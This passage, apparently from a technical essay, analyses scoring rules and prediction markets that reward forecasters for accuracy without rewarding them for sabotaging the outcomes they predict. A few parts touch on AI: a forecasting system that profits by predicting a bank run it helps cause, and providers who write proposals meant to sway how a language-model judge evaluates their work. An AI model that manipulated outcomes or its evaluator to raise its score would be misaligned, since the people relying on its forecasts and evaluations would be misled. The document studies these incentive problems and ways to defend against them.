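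This longer list can fail too. Suppose the engineer can also rescue a shaky project by postponing it, which moves it from (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) to (0, 0.98, 0.02). This change lowers the manager's expected utility from 0.50 to 0.49 and raises his expected payment from 1.68 to 1.96. Engineers do postpone projects to save them, so the example is realistic. Once the list includes shifts like this one, which barely lower her expected utility, δ is close to zero and the bonus she needs becomes very large.

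If the manager is unsure whether the engineer can take an action, she should probably list it. Listing an action he can't take makes her overpay or settle for a less detailed forecast, but omitting one he can take is worse, because she may be paying for sabotage without knowing it.

### Making the list true

A designer can sometimes choose a forecaster, or arrange his work, so that he actually has only a few possible actions. Bacon and colleagues study a software team in which the worker can slow down but not speed up. This is partly a fact about work, but it also assumes that he can't declare a task complete until it is. Their rule pays more for earlier completion, so without that assumption it would reward false claims. Under the rule −20x + 2xy − y², where x is the completion time in weeks and y is the prediction, a worker who predicted six weeks would gain 16 points by declaring the work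 done two weeks before it was. The company needs tests or reviews that catch this.

Their worker also decides which subtasks to split off as separate things to predict, an action that is easy to overlook when listing what a forecaster can do. They find that he is more inclined to split off subtasks whose completion times are positively correlated.

A forecaster may also be able to help decide how a question is resolved. *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, 2016) studies markets where a group of arbiters votes on what happened and may hold stakes in the result. It derives conditions under which payments can get the arbiters to vote truthfully. Where those conditions fail, the designer has to allow for the possibility that an arbiter who trades will profit by changing the recorded outcome, as an engineer might by delaying the launch.

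Accountants deal with this kind of conflict through separation of duties, so the person who handles the money doesn't also keep the books. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) applies the idea to paid advice that language models read and evaluate. In a marketplace for technical work, one model could read the proposals, choose a provider, judge whether the work succeeded and set the payment. A provider might then write a proposal that sways how the model judges the finished work. Della Penna would let proposals influence the choice of provider but base each provider's payment on evidence from outside its own proposal, such as hidden tests or later audits.

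Some influence will usually remain, and Della Penna calculates how much is tolerable. Let γ be what an adviser loses by being dishonest when he can't affect the evaluation, and D the most he could gain from swaying the decision itself. Let L be how much his payment can vary with the recorded result, and ε how far his report can shift the probabilities of that result. Honesty remains his best choice if

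γ > D + 2Lε.

Under the two-outcome quadratic rule, L is 1. If a report can shift the recorded result by 5 percentage points (ε = 0.05), 2Lε is 0.10. An engineer who believes 0.3 and reports 0 loses only 0.09 in expected payment, so this much leakage could make lying profitable. Scaling up the payments doesn't help against leakage, because it multiplies γ and L equally, but it does help against a fixed outside interest D. Using an independent source to settle a random half of the payments would halve the effective leakage.

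A designer can also bar people who can influence the outcome from forecasting. In a company's launch market, this would exclude the engineers, who know most. This loss of information is the main objection to such bans. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, a 2026 working paper from the European Corporate Governance Institute, makes a related case about public prediction markets. It describes the information in their prices as their main social product and concludes that there should be little or no regulation of informed trading "as such". That argument is about traders with information, and a ban aimed at influence need not exclude all of them. It could keep out the developer but admit a tester who reads the results and can't change the code.

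Enforcing the ban is harder. A barred engineer can share the profits of a friend who isn't barred. In the Paris temperature case, if the suspicion of tampering is right, anyone who could get near the sensor with a source of heat could influence the reading, so a ban on the weather service's staff might have missed the culprit.

Zero-sum competition between forecasters doesn't remove the need for a list of their possible actions. A reader commenting on *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a forum post about such contests, pointed out that a forecaster able to act could still change the world to make its own forecast more accurate than its rivals'.

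In the most limited case, the forecaster can act only through its forecast. AI researchers call such a system an oracle. It answers questions about the world and does not pursue goals of its own. An oracle can't leave bugs in the code or heat a sensor. If its forecast couldn't affect the outcome either, its action set would be empty and any strictly proper rule would do.

### When the forecast is the action

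A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, because people read it and respond. Researchers call such forecasts performative. Boeken (2026) gives the example of a Covid forecast that triggers a lockdown and so changes the number of cases. Similarly, an engineer with no power over the board could forecast certain cancellation, and if investors saw the forecast and pulled out, he would collect the payment of 1 that the manager thought he couldn't get.

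The original theory leaves out the possibility that a forecast itself affects the outcome. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) describes a principal-aligned setting in which the designer only observes what happens and makes payments. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note that earlier work of this kind considered forecasters who manipulate the world after predicting, not through the prediction itself. They replace the fixed probability p with a function f, where f(r) is the probability of the event once the forecaster has announced r. An honest forecast is then a fixed point, a report r for which f(r) = r.

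Their example is a newspaper that publishes an AI system's forecast of a bank run. Depositors read it and decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

f(r) = r − (3/2)(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

Three forecasts of a bank run are honest, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, because each becomes the actual probability when people believe it. Under the quadratic rule, 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected payment of 0.91, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer a calm week to a probable run. It earns the most by announcing that a run is certain, which raises both the probability of a run and its expected payment to about 0.95. That forecast slightly overstates the probability and very likely ruins the bank.

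Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper rule, there are cases where exactly one forecast is honest but another pays more. They also show that when f varies smoothly and at random, the best-paying forecast is almost never honest unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) makes the reason easier to see with a simpler model, in which the true probability moves part of the way toward the forecast. Suppose the engineer's launch has a 0.3 chance of being on time, and after the team reads his forecast r, the chance becomes 0.2r + 0.8 × 0.3. If he honestly reports 0.3, his expected payment is 0.79. If he reports 0.29 instead, the chance falls to 0.298. The lower chance raises his expected payment by 0.0008, because a likely failure is easier to forecast, while the error in his report reduces it by only 0.00006.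 For small lies, the loss from the error is proportional to the square of the lie's size, but the effect on the outcome is proportional to the size itself, so some lie always increases his expected payment where G has a slope. His best report is about 0.23, which leaves the launch with a 0.29 chance of being on time.

A principal-aligned rule changes the direction of this incentive. The table shows which forecasts pay best under the quadratic rule, with and without a bonus of 1 for the designer's preferred outcome.

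| Case | Honest forecast | Best-paying forecast | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-time launch, no bonus | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| On-time launch, bonus for on time | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Bank run, no bonus | 0.10, 0.60 or 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Bank run, bonus for no run | 0.10, 0.60 or 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

With the bonus, the bank is about as safe as any forecast can make it. This follows from properness. A forecaster who announces r can't expect more than G(f(r)), the expected payment for honestly forecasting the resulting probabilities. So if announcing r pays at least as much as an honest forecast, G(f(r)) must be at least as high as G at the honest forecast. If the rule is aligned against every shift and its payment strictly rises with the designer's expected utility, the designer therefore gets an outcome at least as good as under the best honest forecast.

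But she gets a worse forecast. The newspaper now reports a 2 percent risk of a run to depositors when the true risk is 8 percent, and the engineer's error has grown from 0.05 to 0.08. With two outcomes, unless the best-paying forecast is 0 or 1, its error equals the sensitivity of the outcome to the forecast, multiplied by the slope of G and divided by the curvature of G. The bonus makes the slope steeper at high probabilities and does not change the curvature. Oesterheld and colleagues prove an upper bound of the same form for any number of outcomes.

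With two outcomes, the designer can make the error as small as she likes by choosing a curve that bends sharply compared with its slope. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential curves for this. In the launch example, G(p) = e^(20p) keeps the error to at most 0.01, and G always rises with the chance of an on-time launch, so it is also aligned. But misreporting by a given amount lowers the forecaster's expected score about 22,000 times as much near p = 0.75 as near p = 0.25. A human expert would put little effort into the low probabilities, and an AI system trained this way might never learn to forecast them well. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule with such a guarantee has this imbalance, and that it grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

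With three or more outcomes, every proper scoring rule leaves some error, which grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence when that influence is small. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes under the quadratic rule. The best-paying forecast was on average a distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities, roughly equivalent to being off by 7 percentage points on two of the five outcomes. The simulations used random linear functions for how the probabilities respond to the forecast, so the average is little guide to how far off any real forecast would be.

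Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee instead of paying for accuracy, and auditing him. The audit is more likely to penalize him the further his report was from the truth. Honesty is then his best choice, since only the expected penalty depends on his report. This could suit an analyst at a bank, whose files an investigator can subpoena. Chan notes that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm, and that the model assumes an auditor who can tell a bad forecast from one that was reasonable at the time.

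For an AI system, the designer can change the training instead. Oesterheld and colleagues consider procedures that hold the outcome probabilities fixed at what the last forecast produced, find the best forecast for those probabilities, and repeat. The system then gets no reward for its effect on the world, and under suitable conditions its forecasts settle at an honest one, which depends on the starting forecast. In the bank example, starting below 60 percent leads to a 10 percent risk of a run, and starting above it leads to a 90 percent risk. The 90 percent forecast would be accurate, but it would also have caused the high risk. They find that a prediction market also ends up close to an honest forecast if each trader is too small to move the price much, but that forecast too could cause the harm it predicts.

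Sometimes a forecast affects the outcome in a way that makes every possible forecast wrong. Boeken and colleagues describe a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid cases is above one half. If distancing always prevents an outbreak and an outbreak always occurs without it, there will be an outbreak only when the forecast is one half or lower, so every forecast is wrong. They suggest asking for two forecasts, one for each policy. Each can be correct, because once the policy is given, the forecast doesn't affect the number of cases. This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the policy. If the public also reads the forecast and stays home on its own, the forecast affects the number of cases through a route the designer didn't list.

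## What changes when the designer is unsure of her own preferences

So far the manager has valued a month's delay at exactly 1/2, on a scale where an on-time launch is worth 1 and a cancellation 0. Few managers could justify such an exact figure, and she may be confident only that the value lies between 0.5 and 0.6, or that a delay is worse than launching on time and better than cancelling. The aligned payments depend on the exact value, so she has to decide what to require of a scoring rule when she knows only a range.

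Call each utility vector she considers possible a candidate. The strict demand protects her whichever candidate is right. For any beliefs p and p′,

u·p′ ≤ u·p for at least one candidate u implies G(p′) ≤ G(p).

The lenient demand applies only when the candidates agree:

u·p′ ≤ u·p for every candidate u implies G(p′) ≤ G(p).

With a single candidate, the strict and lenient demands both reduce to ordinary alignment. They differ on trades such as the engineer's swap of a coin flip between success and cancellation for a 90 percent chance of delay and a 10 percent chance of cancellation. This swap lowers the manager's expected utility from 0.50 to 0.45 if a delay is worth 0.5, but raises it to 0.54 if a delay is worth 0.6. The strict demand forbids the rule from rewarding the swap, while the lenient one allows it.

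### The strict demand leaves only a flat fee

Suppose the engineer can bring about any shift, and the manager's two candidate utility functions assign a delay values of 0.5 and 0.6. Under the strict demand, the rule must be aligned for each candidate. As with known preferences, it must then pay the same for two beliefs if they have the same expected utility under at least one of them.

If a delay is worth 0.5, a certain delay is as good as a 50 percent chance of an on-time launch with cancellation otherwise. If a delay is worth 0.6, the equivalent chance is 60 percent. Both gambles must therefore pay the same as the certain delay, and so the same as each other.

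If a delay is worth 0.5, the 60 percent gamble is as good as a 20 percent chance of an on-time launch and an 80 percent chance of a delay. If a delay is worth 0.6, that same belief is as good as a 68 percent gamble, so the 68 percent gamble pays the same as the 60 percent one. The next steps reach 74 and 80 percent, each covering a fifth of the remaining distance to certain success. Similar steps lead down from 50 percent toward certain cancellation. As long as all payments are finite, G can't jump at either end, so certain success pays no more than certain cancellation. Every other belief is as good as one of these gambles, so G is constant.

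Oesterheld and Conitzer use gambles between the best and worst outcomes as a yardstick in their proof about recommendations. Here the result doesn't depend on how far apart the candidate values are. Values of 0.5 and 0.501 still lead to the same flat fee, but the argument takes more steps.

The result holds for any two candidates that are not positive affine transformations of each other. Such a transformation multiplies by a positive number and adds a constant, which only relabels the scale. A candidate that values every outcome equally forces a flat fee by itself, because no shift then leaves her better off. If one candidate reverses the other, G can neither rise nor fall.

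For any other pair u and v, the changes in probabilities that keep u·p fixed form a space of dimension n − 2, where n is the number of outcomes. The changes that keep v·p fixed form a different space of the same dimension. Together, the two spaces span all n − 1 dimensions in which probabilities can change, so any small change splits into a step that keeps u·p fixed and a step that keeps v·p fixed. G stays the same along both steps. A chain of such changes connects any two beliefs that give every outcome a positive probability, so G is constant across those beliefs. Since G is continuous, it has the same value at the remaining beliefs too.

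With only two outcomes, all candidates that rank an on-time launch higher are transformations of one another, so the manager has a problem only if she doesn't know which outcome she prefers.

A flat fee pays the engineer the same amount for every report, so it is only "weakly proper" (*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, 2024) and gives the engineer no reason to open the test results.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's way around their impossibility result doesn't work here. They imagine an expert who maximizes one score and uses another only to break ties. If the main score follows the designer's known utility, an accuracy score can safely break ties, because the tied recommendations are equally good for her. Under a flat fee, all recommendations are tied, so the expert would follow the accuracy score alone, which would reward sabotage as before.

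Shi and colleagues obtained their richer set of rules by allowing for both uncertain utilities and limited actions. The strict requirement on an unrestricted forecaster can't produce such a set, so the richer set must come from a more lenient requirement, the limits on forecasters, or both.

### Accepting a small loss

The strict demand is so restrictive because it forbids any reward for harm, however slight. A manager willing to accept a little harm could use a rule aligned for the middle of her range, 0.55. The engineer then gains only from shifts that improve her expected utility, calculated with 0.55. The true value of a delay differs from this by at most 0.05, so no shift that pays him can lower her true expected utility by more than 0.05. For example, he would gain by swapping a certain delay for a 56 percent gamble, and if the true value of a delay is 0.6, she would lose 0.04.

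No rule that pays more for a better chance of success over cancellation can guarantee her a smaller limit on her loss. Suppose such a rule pays the same for a certain delay as for a gamble with chance q of success. If a delay is worth 0.6 to her, the engineer gains by swapping it for a slightly better gamble, and she loses almost 0.6 − q. If it is worth 0.5, he gains by swapping a slightly worse gamble for the delay, and she loses almost q − 0.5. At least one of these losses is about 0.05 or more. If no gamble pays the same as the delay, the rule pays more for a delay than for success, or less for a delay than for cancellation, and her possible loss is much larger.

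If the manager can attach probabilities to her candidate preferences, she can average them and apply the rules for known preferences. Her candidates all give success a value of 1 and cancellation a value of 0, so she only has to average the value of a delay. Averaging is harder if she is also unsure how much the launch matters as a whole, because candidates with larger numbers then count for more. The average may also mislead her if the engineer knows more than she does about how bad a delay would be.

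In that case, if she will know by payday how much the delay hurt, it may be better to wait and base the payment on the utility she actually obtained. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe shares that would do this, paying a fixed sum per unit of that utility. Their designer also has private evidence, and they show that she can strictly reward an honest forecast of it. A manager could therefore pay the engineer to predict, say, how many customers will have contracts with a penalty for late delivery, as long as the engineer can't influence the number. But paying on realized utility gives him a new reason to make a delay look less harmful in hindsight.

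Boutilier considers a designer who is unsure of the forecaster's preferences rather than her own. In his example, a mayor is choosing between a park and a banquet hall, and the weatherman advising her has a stake in the hall. If she knows his stake, she can get an honest forecast by compensating him for giving it up. If she knows it only roughly, she can't in general ensure honesty, but Boutilier bounds how much the weatherman can gain by lying, how far his forecast can be from the truth, and how much worse her decision can be.

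Suppose the stake is worth between 0.08 and 0.12, and the mayor adds 0.10 to the forecaster's quadratic score whenever she chooses the park. If the stake is actually worth 0.12, he still gains 0.02 when she books the hall. A lie lowers his expected score by the square of its size, so he would shade his forecast by at most 0.14. He can mislead her only when the chance of rain is within 0.14 of the point where she would switch, and near that point the wrong choice does her relatively little harm.

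### When she only knows the ranking

The lenient demand is most useful to a designer who can rank the outcomes but can't say how far apart they are. One set of probabilities first-order stochastically dominates another if it can result from moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones. With three ranked outcomes, p dominates p′ when

p_1 ≥ p′_1 and p_1 + p_2 ≥ p′_1 + p′_2.

In the launch example, the chance of launching on time is at least as high under p, and so is the chance of launching at all. To see why this matters, rewrite the manager's expected utility as

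u·p = u_3 + (u_2 − u_3)(p_1 + p_2) + (u_1 − u_2)p_1.

The designer knows from her ranking that both gaps between utilities are positive, but not how large they are. A shift therefore helps her under none of the candidate utilities exactly when it raises neither the chance of her best outcome nor the chance of avoiding her worst. These are the only shifts that the lenient demand forbids rewarding.

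The quadratic rule with bonuses of 2, 1 and 0, which kept an engineer from gaining by making outcomes worse, meets this demand. Its expected payment is

G(p) = 1/2 + (1/2)(p_1² + p_2² + p_3²) + 2p_1 + p_2.

The demand covers only shifts of probability from better outcomes to worse ones, and the gaps of 1 between the bonuses already make such shifts unprofitable. The rule is still strictly proper, so the manager can pay for all three probabilities.

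The gap of 1 between neighboring bonuses is the smallest that works. With a smaller gap, an engineer who was almost sure of a delay would gain by ruling out any remaining chance of an on-time launch. Ten ranked outcomes therefore need bonuses from 9 down to 0.

The engineer can now also trade a risk of cancellation for a certain delay, or the reverse. The rule may reward this because the designer can't tell from her ranking alone whether the trade harms her. The table shows what this allows.

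| Chances of on time, late, cancelled | Expected payment | Her expected utility if a delay is worth 0.9 | If a delay is worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| (0.65, 0, 0.35) | 2.07 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 1.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose the project is certain to be a month late unless the engineer skips the safety tests. If he skips them, it will either launch on time or fail an inspection and be cancelled. With a 65 percent chance of launching on time, skipping the tests raises his expected payment by $725 (about 0.07 in units of $10,000). If a delay is really worth 0.9 to the manager, skipping the tests lowers her expected utility from 0.9 to 0.65.

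If a delay is worth only 0.3 to the designer, she loses from the opposite trade. An engineer who starts with even odds of success and cancellation gains 0.25 by making a delay certain, but this lowers the designer's expected utility from 0.5 to 0.3.

The rule pays as much for a certain delay as for a 62 percent chance of success. The manager never stated an exchange rate between the two, but any bonuses she chose would have set one. If a delay could be worth anything from 0 to 1, she could lose about 1/2 or more under any rule that pays more for a better chance of success over cancellation. The same reasoning gave the limit of 0.05 for the narrower range.

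### How knowledge, freedom and detail trade off

The reasoning for known preferences gives the general form of a rule that meets the lenient demand. If a shift leaves her expected utility unchanged under every candidate, it must leave G unchanged too. With candidates u¹ to uᵏ, G can therefore depend on the probabilities only through the k expected utilities:

G(p) = g(u¹·p, …, uᵏ·p),

where g is convex and never falls when all of its inputs rise or stay the same. With one candidate, the designer can pay for a forecast of one number. With two that aren't transformations of each other, she can pay for two numbers, which is a full forecast when there are three outcomes. A continuous range works the same way, because only the candidates at its extremes matter.

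Under the lenient demand, a designer who knows less about her preferences can pay for more detail, but she gives up protection against some shifts that may be harmful. A government that valued an attack on either of two cities at 0 could not safely pay for a forecast of the location. Suppose instead that it is unsure which attack would be worse. One candidate utility function values an attack on the first city at 0.1 and an attack on the second at 0, and the other reverses these values. The government can now pay for a forecast of the location, but the lenient demand also permits a reward for turning a 10 percent risk in each city into a 21 percent risk in the first alone. This is permitted because only one candidate has to favor the shift, and under the first candidate the government's expected utility rises from 0.810 to 0.811.

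For the launch, the manager can see the trade-off in the bonuses. Suppose she knows that a delay is worth between a and b. The shifts that fail to help her under every candidate are combinations of two trades: swapping a certain delay for a gamble with chance a of success, and swapping a gamble with chance b for a certain delay. Under the quadratic rule, the smallest on-time bonus that rules out a reward for either is

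(1 + max(a, 1 − a)) / (b − a),

and the matching bonus for a late launch is b times that, minus 1. Any shift that the rule rewards must help her under some candidate in the range, so its cost under the true one is always less than b − a.

| Value of a delay | Bonus for on time | Bonus for late | Rewarded harm is always below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
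| Between 0.5 and 0.6 | 15 | 8 | 0.1 |

As she narrows the range, the rule guards against more shifts, but the bonuses grow. If there is a limit on what she can pay for a successful launch, she has to scale all the payments down. The accuracy payment then makes up at most a third of the total with the widest range and at most a sixteenth with the narrowest. If she knew her preferences exactly, the bonus would have to be infinite, which also shows why no strictly proper rule is aligned for an unrestricted forecaster when there are three outcomes.

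Limiting the forecaster's actions changes this, because disagreement among the candidates matters only for shifts he can cause. If the engineer can delay a launch but can't affect the chance of cancellation, the candidates agree on everything he can do. The quadratic rule with a bonus of 1 for an on-time launch then meets even the strict demand, and the manager still gets a full forecast.

A rule can also meet the strict demand when the candidates disagree, if the forecaster can shift the probabilities in only one direction. Suppose he can only postpone a shaky project, which makes both success and cancellation less likely. Bonuses of 1 for success, 0 for a delay and 1 for cancellation ensure that he never gains by postponing. However, they also discourage him from postponing when it would help. If he could change the probabilities of success, delay and cancellation from (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) to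 (0, 0.98, 0.02), his expected payment would fall from 1.48 to 1.00, although the manager would be better off if a delay is worth 0.6 to her. And if he can in fact get the project cancelled, the rule pays him to do so.

The manager may instead know that the engineer's options are far apart in expected utility. Boeken and colleagues rely on a minimum difference Δ between any two actions, and their method can tolerate some uncertainty about preferences. Suppose she values a delay at 0.55, give or take 0.05, and any two options differ by at least 0.1 in expected utility calculated at 0.55. The error can't reverse the order of any two options, so she can pay him her utility at 0.55 plus one tenth of the quadratic rule. He will then prefer the option that is better for her at every value in that range, and he will still have a reason to report all three probabilities honestly.

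## Why the cost grows with the number of forecasters

No single engineer knows everything that could delay a launch, so the manager may want to ask ten people. She could pay each of them separately under the repaired quadratic rule, which has a bonus of 1 for an on-time launch. None of them would then gain from sabotage, but she would pay repeatedly for the same information. In *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, Conitzer gives an example with three forecasters. Two have the same piece of information and the third has a different one. Either piece alone justifies a forecast of 0.7, and the two together justify 0.9. Paid separately, all three earn the same amount, although one of the two who share information adds nothing. A hundred more people with the shared piece would each earn that amount too.

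### How the payments cancel

The usual remedy is a market scoring rule, which Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes. Forecasters take turns revising a single public forecast, starting from one that the designer supplies. A forecaster who changes the report from r to r′ receives the score of his new report and pays the score of the old one, so if outcome i occurs he gets

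S(r′, i) − S(r, i).

The forecaster can't affect the second term, so under a proper rule reporting honestly is still his best option. He can also guarantee himself zero by leaving the forecast unchanged.

Suppose Conitzer's three forecasters start from 0.5 under the quadratic rule and the launch is on time. The first moves the forecast to 0.7 and receives 0.16. The second has nothing to add, so he receives nothing. The third moves it to 0.9 and receives 0.08. Each forecaster receives the score of his own report minus the score of the one before it, so the scores in between cancel and the total of 0.24 is the score of the last report, 0.99, minus the score of the starting one, 0.75.

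The designer's cost therefore depends on where the forecast starts and ends, not on how many people moved it. As Hanson puts it, groups cost no more than individuals. If the manager starts the forecast at 0.5, she loses at most 0.25, and loses that much only if the last report is certain and correct. For the logarithmic rule, Chen and Pennock bound the loss at b times the logarithm of the number of outcomes when the starting forecast treats them all as equally likely. This is about 0.69 for two outcomes and b = 1.

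Hanson also notes that the designer minimizes her expected payment by starting the forecast at her own belief. If the manager believes the launch has a 0.9 probability of being on time and starts the forecast there, she expects to pay at most 0.09, even if the forecasters learn the outcome for certain. But her largest possible loss rises to 0.81, because the launch may still be late.

### Betting against a colleague

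A market built from a principal-aligned rule isn't itself aligned. Under the repaired quadratic rule, every report's score includes the bonus of 1 for an on-time launch. The market pays a forecaster the score of his new report minus the score of the old one, so this bonus cancels too.

He is left with a bet on the difference between his report and the previous one. If he moves the forecast from r to r′, an on-time launch pays him 2(r′ − r) more than a late one. When he lowers the forecast, this number is negative and he holds a short position, meaning he gains if the launch is late. An engineer who lowers the forecast from 0.8 to 0.6 loses 0.12 if the launch is on time and gains 0.28 if it is late.

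In a market, a forecaster who honestly reports p expects a profit of (p − r)², where r is the previous report. He can therefore profit by moving the true probability as far as possible from what his colleagues believe, and the more confident they are of success, the more he earns by causing a failure. A lone forecaster who believes the chance of on-time delivery is 0.9 gains only 0.09 under the plain quadratic rule by making lateness certain. In a market where the last report was 0.9, the same sabotage earns him 0.81.

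In the example from the reader's comment on *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, everyone expects Bob to win the presidential election, so one forecaster bribes him to drop out and bets on Alice.

To remove the incentive, the designer has to give each forecaster an outcome bonus that doesn't cancel. The curve (p − r)² falls fastest at p = 0, where its slope is −2r, so the smallest sufficient bonus for an on-time launch is 2r. With this bonus, an honest forecaster's expected payment is p² + r², which never falls as the chance of success rises. The table shows the effect on an engineer who believes the chance is 0.6 when the previous report is 0.8, which makes his bonus 1.6.

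| What he does | Expected payment without the bonus | With a bonus of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the launch alone and reports 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Reports 0.6, then makes lateness certain | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Makes lateness certain and reports 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Makes an on-time launch certain and reports 1 | 0.04 | 1.64 |

With more than two outcomes, the manager can run the market on a single number, her expected utility. If the score comes from the curve g(m) = m² and the last report implied an expected utility of m, each forecaster needs an extra payment of 2m times the utility the manager actually obtains.

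### The bill for ten forecasters

Suppose the manager starts the forecast at 0.5 and asks ten engineers in turn. The first is certain the launch will be on time and moves the forecast to 1. The other nine agree and leave it there, and the launch is on time.

The first engineer followed a report of 0.5, so his bonus is 1. Each of the others followed a report of 1 and gets a bonus of 2. The bonuses total 19, and the market itself pays another 0.25, all to the first engineer. At $10,000 per unit, the manager owes $192,500, nearly all of it to engineers who told her nothing new. Without alignment, the same forecast would have cost her $2,500.

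The manager can avoid part of this cost. A forecaster's expected payment is p² + r², and the r² comes only from the previous forecaster's report, growing as that report gets more optimistic. She could charge him r² as a flat entry fee, which wouldn't change his incentives, and he still wouldn't expect to lose money by taking part. The total would fall from 19.25 to 10. But his payment would then no longer depend on the previous report. He would get 1 − (1 − r′)² if the launch is on time and lose r′² if it is late. This is equivalent to ten separate contracts, so the manager would again pay repeatedly for the same information.

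Shi and colleagues proved that growth of this kind is unavoidable. Roughly, any principal-aligned mechanism with n forecasters costs the designer, in the worst case, on the order of n times as much as one that isn't aligned. In the example with ten forecasters, the ratio is 77 without the entry fees and 40 with them, and both ratios grow in proportion to n as n gets large.

The theorem assumes a one-round market and known utilities. For the comparison, forecasters must also have some stake in being honest, since otherwise paying them nothing would be aligned and free. In Shi and colleagues' corrected definition, a one-round mechanism guarantees incentive c if, whatever the others report, each forecaster faces a rule that provides incentive c over a lazy dummy report.

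Suppose n forecasters each face an aligned rule with incentive c, and all of them are certain of the best outcome and say so. Each must get at least c more than he would have expected if he had been certain of the worst outcome. That expectation must be at least zero, or he would have refused to take part in that case. Each forecaster therefore gets at least c, and the designer pays at least nc in total. For the quadratic rule c is 0.25, so ten aligned forecasters cost at least 2.5, while an ordinary market gives all ten the same incentive for at most 0.25.

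Chen and Pennock say the extra cost arises because the designer has to subsidize each forecaster separately. If one engineer bets on the launch and another bets against it, their bets offset each other in the designer's accounts. But the engineer who bet against it can still leave a bug in the code, and his colleague's losses don't deter him.

The argument depends on forecasters being free to stay out. Instead of paying a bonus of 2r for an on-time launch, the manager could charge each forecaster 2r for a late one. This deters sabotage equally well and never costs her more than the ordinary market does. However, an engineer who agrees with a forecast of 0.9 would expect to lose 0.18 by taking part. One who comes after a forecast of 0.5 would take part only if he put the chance of success above about 0.87, so the manager would hear mostly from optimists. She could make participation a condition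 of the job, but her engineers would probably want higher salaries.

### What she should expect to pay

The worst case occurs only when everyone is confident of success and turns out to be right. The table shows the manager's expected cost when the first of ten engineers moves the forecast from 0.5 to the true chance of an on-time launch and the other nine agree.

| True chance of an on-time launch | Ordinary market | With bonuses | With bonuses and entry fees |
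|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 15.64 | 8.10 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 19.25 | 10.00 |

Alignment has a low expected cost for a project that will probably fail, because the manager pays the bonuses only if the launch is on time, which is also when she can best afford them. For a project with even odds, the expected cost is higher but still well below the maximum. However, the comparison with an ordinary market is worse than the theorem suggests, because an ordinary market costs nothing when no forecaster has information to add.

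In the first row, the version with entry fees is even cheaper than the ordinary market because the engineer who brought the bad news expects to earn less. He expects only 0.01, compared with 0.16 in an ordinary market.

Markets on rare disasters, including the terrorism markets that people feared most in 2003, are the most expensive to align because the typical cost is close to the worst case. If a government asks about a terrorist attack and the forecast stands at a 99 percent chance of no attack, the government will almost certainly have to pay each forecaster a bonus of 1.98.

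The logarithmic rule costs even more. If the designer accepts only reports between 0.01 and 0.99, the bonus after a report of 0.99 is about 9.2 per forecaster. In an ordinary logarithmic market starting from 0.5, she could lose at most about 0.7 in total, however many forecasters take part.

### Cheaper ways to ask

Asking fewer people cuts the bill roughly in proportion. When the forecast is 0.5 and the next engineer agrees with it, asking him costs the manager an expected $5,000, or $2,500 with the entry fee. She should stop when another opinion is worth less to her than it costs.

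The manager can't judge a forecaster's value by how far he moves the forecast. Conitzer describes an event that happens only if two facts match, with each forecaster knowing one of them. Suppose the launch will be on time only if the hardware and software teams have built to the same version of a specification, and each of two engineers knows which version one team used. If one version is slightly more common, the first engineer can move the forecast only from 0.50 to 0.51 or 0.49. But the second can infer from this small move what the first one knows, and therefore whether the launch will be on time. If the manager drops the first engineer because he barely moved the forecast, the second can't tell her much either.

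**Shrinking the payments** keeps everyone in the market but gives each engineer less reason to work on the forecast. If the manager divides all the payments by ten, ten engineers cost her at most $10,000 with entry fees, the same as one engineer at full scale. The expected reward for reading the test results falls from $900 to $90, so an engineer won't read them if doing so takes time he values at $200. A better design can't avoid this, because an aligned mechanism with a total budget of B can guarantee each of n forecasters an incentive of at most B/n. Small payments may be enough if the engineers already know the answer from their daily work and only need a reason to state it honestly.

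Paying less than the full bonus loses no information but leaves some reward for sabotage. A forecaster can gain at most a quarter of the square of the shortfall. After a report of 1, a bonus of 1.5 instead of 2 lets him gain at most 0.0625, or $625, and saves the manager $5,000 when the launch succeeds. Few engineers would risk their jobs for $625. Di and colleagues' model of two employees supports relying on outside incentives like the risk of losing a job. Relying on them would be less safe where the harmful act is just working a little more slowly, which a manager may never notice.

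Paying bonuses only to forecasters who can influence the outcome saves the most when there are few of them. If two of the ten engineers can delay the launch and the other eight only see test results, the bonuses total at most 4 instead of 19. If those two report first, the maximum falls to 3, because the first of them follows the starting report of 0.5. This order needn't lose information, since the other eight can still correct the first two reports.

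But the manager has to get the list right. A tester without a bonus who lowers the forecast from 0.9 to 0.3 will receive $12,000 more if the launch is late than if it is on time. If he can in fact delay the launch, he has a strong reason to do so. Being on the list can also be worth up to $20,000, so employees have a reason to exaggerate or increase their influence.

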